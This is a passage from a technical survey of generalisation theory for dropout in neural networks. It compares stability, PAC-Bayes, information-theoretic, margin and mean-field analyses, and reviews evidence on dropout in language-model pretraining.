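The bound is very sensitive to β. With n = 10,000, T = 100,000 and L = c = 1, the bound is 0.09 for β = 1 and about 4 for β = 10. Replacing L² with √q·L² at q = 0.5 lowers the bound by 16% for β = 1 and by 3% for β = 10. The ReLU network of the margin proof has no finite β, because its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off.

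Like a class-wide bound, stability limits the gap between training and population loss, not the training loss itself. A procedure that never changes the weights is perfectly stable, however high its training loss. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues combine stability with a standard result on how quickly gradient descent reduces the training loss to bound the population loss. They have no such result for neural networks.

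### Dropout in generalised linear models

*To Drop or Not to Drop* (Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) analyses dropout using the gradient of the masked model itself, but only for models with no hidden layer. The loss is ℓ(θ·x; y), a convex function of a linear prediction. Each training step keeps each input coordinate with probability 1/2 and doubles the ones it keeps.

In this setting, dropout makes the average loss more curved. Suppose all inputs are multiples of (1, 1). Without dropout, moving θ in the direction (1, −1) changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction. With dropout, the loss does change in that direction, because a mask often keeps one coordinate and drops the other. In general, dropout adds curvature of at least Δ in every direction, where Δ is the smallest value of E[x_j²] over the input coordinates j. A loss with at least a fixed amount of curvature in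 every direction is called strongly convex, and gradient descent on such a loss is stable however long it runs.

The theorem assumes that inputs have length at most B and that ℓ, as a function of the prediction, has slope at most G and second derivative at least 1. Step t has size 1/(Δ₁t), where Δ₁ is the version of Δ computed from the sample. After T steps, the expected dropout loss on fresh data exceeds the lowest possible dropout loss by at most the order of

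G²B² ln T/(Δ₁T) + G²B² ln n/(Δn).

When T ≥ n², this falls as 1/n up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√n for convex losses in general. Unlike most stability results, it covers optimisation as well as generalisation.

The assumptions are more restrictive than they look. The logistic loss does not satisfy them as stated, because its second derivative is at most 1/4 and approaches zero for confident predictions. The bound also depends implicitly on dimension. The E[x_j²] sum to at most B², so with p coordinates Δ is at most B²/p, and the second term is at least of order G²p ln n/n. One data set in the paper's experiments has 22,178 word features and about 700 training documents, so p/n is about 31.

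The theorem also bounds the dropout loss rather than the ordinary loss. For squared error, the dropout loss is the ordinary loss plus the penalty Σ θ_j² E[x_j²]. Jain and colleagues write that standard arguments then give a rate of 1/√n for the ordinary loss. This rate requires the keep probability to approach 1 as n grows, as does the bound of Mou and colleagues. For example, if x and y are always 1, dropout training at q = 1/2 converges to θ = 1/2. The squared error there is 0.25 with any amount of data, although θ = 1 has no error.

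Jain and colleagues removed part of the training data and recorded how much the test error changed. For logistic regression on the word data, the error changed less with dropout than with an ordinary squared-weight penalty. Dropout had a similar advantage over plain gradient descent for a deep network on MNIST, a case their stability theorems do not cover. They suggest that the pre-trained network was in a region where the loss is locally convex.

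### What passes through a layer

McAllester also gives a PAC-Bayes bound in which the prior is the average of the posterior over all possible training sets, and suggests that this bound may eventually explain dropout better. Computing this prior requires knowing the data distribution. The expected divergence of the posterior from it is the mutual information between the training set and the weights, which measures how much information the weights contain about the training set and is zero if the two are independent.

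The information-theoretic approach works with this quantity directly, one example at a time. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

(1/(√2·n)) Σ √I(X_i, Y_i; W),

where I(X_i, Y_i; W) is the mutual information between training example i and the trained weights W. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, sharpen this for networks with dropout. They split the information into a part about the input and a part about the label, and replace I(X_i, Y_i; W) by

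F · I(X_i; W | Y_i) + I(Y_i; W).

The factor F is the product of 1 − (1 − q)^width over the layers that dropout masks. The mask removes every unit in a layer with probability (1 − q)^width, and then no information about the input gets through. If even one unit survives, its output could in the worst case still identify the input, so the proof includes no reduction for that case.

For a layer of 512 units with q = 0.5, the factor is 1 − 2⁻⁵¹², which differs from 1 by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵. Even a hundred such layers would make no visible difference. Halving the information in one layer of this width would require a q of about 0.00135, which leaves 0.7 active units on average. The factor becomes noticeable only in very narrow layers. For example, ten layers of five units each give F = 0.73 at q = 0.5.

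He and colleagues say that F decays exponentially with depth, using the approximation (1 − q)^width ≈ 1 − q·width. This is accurate only when q·width is much smaller than 1, which means the mask usually removes the whole layer. For 512 units and q = 0.5, the approximation gives a probability of −255.

The label term would remain even if F were much smaller. With K classes, I(Y_i; W) can be as large as ln K. At that maximum, the bound exceeds 1 for K = 10, regardless of the inputs. This is the relevant case when a network memorises its labels.

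The mask also has to stay on during prediction, because the factor comes from the randomness of the layers. The rescaled network has no randomness, so each layer's factor is 1.

The remaining difficulty is evaluating the information, which He and colleagues do only in two simple cases, neither of which describes dropout training by gradient descent. In the first, each weight takes a finite number of values, and they bound the information about every single example by the entropy of all the weights. The resulting bound grows with the size of the network and does not shrink as n grows. In the second, training uses the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random with probability proportional to a prior times e^(−a·training loss). Before accounting for dropout, the gap is then at most a/(4n). This bound shrinks as n grows if a is fixed, but fitting a large data set closely generally requires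 a to grow with n, and at a = n the bound is 0.25.

### The approaches side by side

In the table, "training succeeds" means that the theorem itself guarantees a low loss after training. The other bounds need a measured or assumed training loss.

| Approach | Bounded quantity | Predictor | Main assumptions | Training succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (Mianjy and Arora) | Average test error during training | Rescaled full network; a second theorem covers sub-networks | Margin on the whole distribution, enormous width, one pass over the data | Yes |
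| Weight norms (Arora and colleagues) | Generalisation gap | Full network | Small weighted activations, retentive inputs | No |
| PAC-Bayes (McAllester) | Expected loss | Random masks plus Gaussian noise | Bounded loss; prior and q fixed before seeing the data | No |
| PAC-Bayes over masks (Dhayalkar) | Expected loss | Random sub-networks | Prior independent of the data, which the trained weights violate | No |
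| PAC-Bayes (Safder and Kim) | Test error | Random noise in the last layer | Separate data for the prior | No |
| Stability (Hardt and colleagues) | Expected gap | Trained network without masks | Smooth loss, bounded gradients, limited steps; dropout only masks the gradient | Only for convex losses |
| Strong convexity (Jain and colleagues) | Excess dropout loss | Linear model with masked inputs | Strongly convex loss, no input feature close to zero throughout | Yes |
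| Information (He and colleagues) | Expected gap | Network with masks on | Weights reveal little about each example | No |

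## Do these results show that dropout helps, and do they fit real training?

Dropout makes the guarantee in the margin theorem worse. Because γ = qΓ, where Γ is the margin of the data without a mask, the error bound grows as q⁻² and the required width as q⁻⁸, up to logarithms. Compared with no dropout, q = 0.8 multiplies the error bound by about 1.6 and the required width by about 6, while q = 0.5 multiplies them by 4 and 256. With Γ = 0.2 and 10⁸ steps, the bound on the test error is 3% without dropout and 12% at q = 0.5.

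Mianjy and Arora nevertheless describe their results as "agnostic to the dropout rate". This is true only if γ stays fixed as the dropout rate changes, which requires changing the data. A margin of γ = 0.1 requires Γ = 0.1 without dropout but Γ = 0.2 at q = 0.5, so this comparison gives dropout an easier problem. They partly acknowledge this dependence in a remark on their margin assumption, noting that removing the scaling by q would introduce powers of 1/q into the required width.

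One NeurIPS reviewer of Mianjy and Arora's paper asked how the result differs from the one for training without dropout. The reviewer expected a better guarantee because dropout generalises better in practice, but the theorem does not provide one. Another reviewer wondered whether the results came mainly from the max-norm constraint rather than from dropout. They come from neither, because the constraint almost never takes effect and the dropout mask only reduces the margin.

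Dropout worsens the error bound in two ways, which together make it grow as 1/q². Each unit misses a fraction 1 − q of the updates, and the weights must move 1/q times as far because a sub-network's output is smaller. The proof's limit on the step size is pessimistic and could be relaxed in proportion to 1/q. With these larger steps, the bound would grow only as 1/q, but it would still be worse with dropout than without it.

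A weaker upper bound does not show that dropout hurts. True test errors of 2% without dropout and 1% with it would satisfy both bounds above. To rank the two methods, a theorem would need the exact errors or a lower bound for one method that exceeds the upper bound for the other. The setting also leaves dropout little to improve, because the labels contain no noise and every training example is new.

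### Faster learning from long documents

Some other bounds, such as McAllester's, do shrink with dropout, but only by a constant factor and only if the weights and the training error stay the same. *Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014) proves a larger improvement, a change in the rate of learning, for linear classifiers, which have no hidden units. The inputs are documents, where x_j is the number of times word j appears, and dropout deletes each occurrence with probability 1 − q.

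The proof assumes that each document has a label and a topic, and that, given the topic, the word counts are independent Poisson variables. (A Poisson variable is a random count whose variance equals its mean.) Let d be the number of words in the vocabulary, n the number of training documents, and N the average document length for the topic with the shortest documents. Training picks the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the shortened training documents, averaged over masks. Up to constants and logarithms, its excess error on full documents is at most

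(d/n)^(1/(2q)) + 1/√N.

The standard bound without dropout is √(d/n), and dropout at q = 0.5 replaces it with d/n + 1/√N. With d/n = 0.01, the part that depends on n falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But for documents of 100 words, the 1/√N term adds 0.1, which cancels the gain. Documents must have 10,000 words before that term falls to 0.01.

The faster rate arises because shortened documents are harder to classify than full ones. The classifier's score w·x sums contributions from many words, so it is roughly Gaussian. Keeping only a fraction q of the words multiplies the score's mean and variance by q, and so multiplies the ratio of mean to standard deviation by √q. If this ratio is 2.5 on full documents, the error is 0.6% on full documents and 3.9% on half documents. In general, the error on full documents is the error on shortened ones raised to the power 1/q, up to logarithmic factors. A classifier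 that has learned to do well on half documents therefore does much better on full ones.

The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- The evidence is spread over many words. If a handful of words decided the label, deletion could remove all of them.
- There are finitely many topics, none of them too rare, and each favours one label by at least a fixed amount.
- On shortened documents, some linear classifier does almost as well as always choosing the likelier label for the topic.

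Unlike the margin assumption, these assumptions allow noisy labels. But the excess error is measured against the best linear classifier for shortened documents, which may not be the best for full ones. Wager and colleagues prove that dropout leaves the ideal decision boundary unchanged if document length does not depend on the topic. When that boundary is curved, dropout can still change the best linear approximation to it, and with enough data, training without dropout does better.

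The theorem also compares one upper bound with another, so it does not prove that ordinary training is slower. *Altitude Training* provides more direct evidence from experiments on film reviews, with up to 1,200 training documents and about 51,000 word features. As the training set grew, logistic regression with more dropout improved faster at first and then levelled off, which is the pattern the theory predicts. A larger set of 25,000 training reviews gave similar results, although it was still too small for the learning curves to cross.

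### When the labels are noisy

Mori and Mignacco calculate the test error exactly, which avoids the problem of comparing upper bounds. In their model, a fixed "teacher" network labels random Gaussian inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν added to each label. A two-layer "student" network learns from these labels with dropout and the squared loss, using a new example at each step. Only the student's hidden layer changes during training, and its activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve.

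The calculation is possible because the test error depends only on the inner products between the weight vectors of the student and the teacher. As the input dimension and the number of steps grow in proportion, these inner products stop fluctuating and follow a set of differential equations. A simulation with 50,000 input coordinates agreed closely with the equations.

For a teacher with k hidden units and a student with m, the best keep probability early in training is the positive solution q of

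η(k/3 + ν²)(4(m − 1)q² + 3q) = 2k,

or 1 if the solution is larger than 1. This assumes that the student's weights start close to zero. The left-hand side grows with the noise, so more noise calls for more dropout. For a two-unit student, a one-unit teacher and η = 1, the best keep probability is 0.91 without noise, 0.77 at ν = 0.3 and 0.34 at ν = 1.

Dropout helps by making the hidden units' errors more independent. In this small example, both of the student's units should align with the teacher's single unit, but noise also pushes them in irrelevant directions. Without dropout, both units learn from the same noisy examples, so they pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, the units are trained on partly different examples, so their errors partly cancel. Each unit also gets fewer updates, so it aligns less well with the teacher. At ν = 0.3, the benefit of more independent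 errors outweighed the weaker alignment, and q = 0.68 gave a clearly lower test error than no dropout.

Early in training, a smaller step size reduces test error faster than dropout does. At ν = 1 and step size η = 1, the test error initially rises without dropout and falls with the best keep probability q. With η reduced to about 0.19 and no dropout, it falls about twice as fast as with dropout at η = 1. Mori and Mignacco show that when q and η can both be chosen, the best early choice is always q = 1, which means no dropout.

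Later in training, the student can reach a plateau on which all its units have learned roughly the same thing. For very small steps and a wide student, the best keep probability on this plateau is 11/12, and the gain from dropout is modest. The student normally leaves the plateau when its units specialise in different parts of the task, but heavy dropout can prevent this. Little or no dropout throughout training is therefore best when there is little noise. At ν = 1, however, a student with q = 0.7 that never specialised ended with a lower error than one with q = 0.96 that did.

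Noisy labels rule out any positive margin, so the margin theorem cannot cover the case where dropout helps most here. But these results, like the margin theorem, assume that every example is new. They describe noise that the network picks up from recent examples, and do not show whether dropout stops a network from memorising a training set it trains on many times.

### What a lazy network cannot learn efficiently

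The margin proof keeps the network in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a linear model in fixed features. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can worsen generalisation, using noisy 2-XOR data, in which two coordinates determine the label and the other d − 2 are noise.

On these data, they compared two kinds of classifier:

- A kernel classifier outputs a weighted sum Σ β_i K(x_i, x) over the training examples, where K is the neural tangent kernel. With at most d² examples, its test error almost certainly stays above a fixed constant, whatever the weights β_i.
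- A regularised network minimises the logistic loss plus a very small multiple of the sum of its squared weights. With at least four hidden ReLU units, its test error is at most of order √(d/n).

For a fixed accuracy, the regularised network therefore needs on the order of d examples, while the kernel classifier needs at least on the order of d². With d = 10,000 and 100 million examples, the kernel classifier's error is still above its constant lower bound, while the upper bound on the network's error is about 1%, ignoring constant factors.

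The network has an advantage over the kernel because it can change its features. Four units that point along the positive and negative directions of the two relevant coordinates are enough to separate the classes. The kernel's features come from infinitely many random units, most of which respond mainly to the noise coordinates. Concentrating on the few useful units would require a very large weight norm.

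The lower bound also applies to lazy training with dropout. In a very wide lazy network, the mask only scales the kernel by q, so the trained network is still a kernel classifier, apart from its random initial output. The margin on these data is of order q/d, so the margin theorem requires on the order of d²/q² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on d. Training outside the lazy regime can reduce this d² dependence by a factor of d.

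Mianjy and Arora cite Wei and colleagues as evidence that explicit regularisation can reduce the number of examples needed. But that reduction comes from leaving the lazy regime, which Mianjy and Arora's proof does not allow. Wei and colleagues also used a penalty on squared weights rather than dropout, and their comparison does not show that training without the penalty would fail outside the lazy regime.

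The result about the regularised network also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds them in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under conditions that exclude the ReLU.

### Dropout in wide networks that learn features

Two recent papers analyse dropout outside the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues study two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where the output is the average of the m units' contributions instead of their sum divided by √m. Each unit can then move a long way during training and learn new features. Their theorem covers gradient descent with the squared loss on a fixed training set, with a new mask at each step. They multiply the gradient by m so that the step size η sets how far each unit moves.

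The effect of dropout as m grows depends on how η and q change with m. The table lists the five possible limits.

| Step size η | Keep probability q | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Random masking of the updates |
| Goes to zero | Proportional to η, and much larger than 1/m | Random masking, in continuous time |
| Goes to zero | Much larger than both η and 1/m | Nothing |
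| Much smaller than 1/m | Of order 1/m | The dropout regulariser |
| Of order 1/m | Of order 1/m | Masking, the regulariser and noise in the output |

The results in the table are all proved except the last, which is a conjecture with an informal derivation. The first row, in which the mask only decides which units to update, is closest to normal practice. Nobody training a network reduces the step size or keep probability to near zero just because the network is wide.

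The regulariser disappears in the first row because it shrinks as 1/m when m units share the output equally. To keep it, q must be of order 1/m, so that only a few units are on at each step, and the step size must be tiny. Chizat and colleagues point out that one can instead add the regulariser to the loss and use larger steps. The weight-norm bounds that link this regulariser to the generalisation gap therefore concern an effect that fades as networks of this kind get wider.

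Chizat and colleagues separated the effects at finite width by training two-layer ReLU networks of 4,000 units on two classes of MNIST. Masking only the updates did almost as well as full dropout and matched its faster progress early in training. Adding an independent mask to the computation of the output did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it. Using the same mask for both, which is ordinary dropout, gave the small remaining benefit.

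These results partly explain why masking the updates might help. A unit that is on takes a step of size η/q, which can be larger than the curvature of the loss would allow if every unit took it. Much of that curvature comes from all the units changing the output together, so its effect depends on the average step. With q = 0.5, individual units can take steps twice as large while the average step stays the same. This explanation concerns the speed and stability of training and doesn't directly address the error on new data.

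Maass and Chizat extended the comparison to residual networks, with a fixed keep probability and a scaling in which every layer learns features. They ran dropout and update masking from the same initial weights with the same masks. The difference between the two vanishes as the networks get deeper, at least over a fixed training time. The theorem also covers stochastic depth, a variant of dropout that switches off whole layers. In that case, the difference shrinks only as 1/√L for L layers, however wide they are.

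In experiments on the MNIST digits 4 and 7, with q = 0.5, the test-loss curves of dropout and update masking came together as the networks grew, but stayed distinct from the curve for training without masks. The networks had up to 1,024 layers or 1,024 units per layer, but the signal passed between layers had a width of only 10.

The theorems in both papers describe how the weights change during training, but neither paper bounds the test error. Maass and Chizat list whether update masking has a statistical benefit as an open problem. The theorems also require smoother functions than a standard ReLU network computes.

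The equivalence does not hold in the margin proof's regime, where the noise that the dropout mask adds to the output does not shrink as the network gets wider. The margin theorem and the large-network results therefore describe different kinds of dropout training.

### Is dropout still used in large models?

The evidence on whether dropout helps is mixed. Chizat and colleagues say dropout is still used for large-scale models, and Maass and Chizat cite recent work both for and against it. For language models, whether it helps seems to depend largely on how often training repeats its data.

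*No Train No Gain* (2023) noted that even the largest language models were typically trained on each text at most once, because text was abundant. In this setting, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and, after further training, on a question-answering benchmark. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it. The paper describes a recent trend of omitting dropout from very large training runs.

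Since then, good new text has become scarcer. According to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), repeating data is now common, but too much repetition leads to overfitting. To reduce this overfitting, the paper proposes a variant of dropout that acts on tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists a well-chosen dropout rate among the remedies others have proposed for overfitting on repeated data.

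A related experiment illustrates how strongly the benefit of noise can depend on repetition. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested BPE-dropout, which randomly changes how text divides into tokens rather than switching off units. The models had 45 million parameters, and the dropout rate was 0.05. The table shows how BPE-dropout changed the loss on new text, in bits per byte.

| Passes over the data | Change in loss |
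|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The noise made the models slightly worse when the data were fresh and much better after 16 passes. This fits the same pattern, although it is not direct evidence about ordinary dropout.

The margin theorem covers a single pass over new data. For language models, dropout appears not to help in this setting and is more likely to help when training makes repeated passes over the same data, which the theorem does not cover. The language-model results do not contradict the theorem, because it concerns much simpler networks and includes no claim that dropout helps.

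### Guarantees for deep networks and repeated data

Some guarantees allow many layers and repeated passes. McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound holds for any architecture and training procedure, but it applies to a predictor that uses both dropout masks and Gaussian noise. Safder and Kim's certificate covers a deep image classifier, but one with Gaussian noise in its last layer instead of dropout. Neither result guarantees in advance that training will succeed.

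For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, theorists have published several new bounds in 2026:

- Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, bound the excess error of transformers with one or more layers, using the ranks and norms of their weight matrices.
- *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) considers transformers that compute with fixed precision. For a given total amount of text, it shows that longer training examples can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than more examples.
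- *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) also treats deep transformers, and cites a bound by Mwigo and Dasgupta for a shallow transformer trained by gradient descent.

Nobody seems to have published a bound of this kind for a transformer trained with dropout.

Other recent theory about dropout in deep networks addresses different questions. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) analyses very wide networks before training. If the same input passes through a network twice with different masks, its two representations become less similar from layer to layer. As a result, information about how similar two inputs are survives for only a limited number of layers. In networks whose initial weights would best preserve this information without dropout, that number scales as (1 − q)^(−1/3) with ReLU units and (1 − q)^(−1/2) with smooth ones when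 the dropout rate 1 − q is small.

The theory suggests concentrating dropout in the layers near the input. In experiments on images, speech and financial data, this improved fully connected networks most consistently and gave smaller gains for transformers. The experiments measure performance on new data, which the theory does not bound.

Yao (2026), in *Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks*, studies how large a ReLU network must be to approximate any function of d inputs with r bounded derivatives when a random mask keeps each connection independently with probability q. For a fixed q, reaching error ε with a fixed high probability requires a size that grows roughly as ε^(−max(d/r, 2)) as ε shrinks. Smoother functions need ever smaller networks without masks, but with masks the exponent never falls below 2 because the network needs many redundant connections to average out the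 noise. Halving the error therefore takes at least about four times the size. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that they would generalise from a finite sample.
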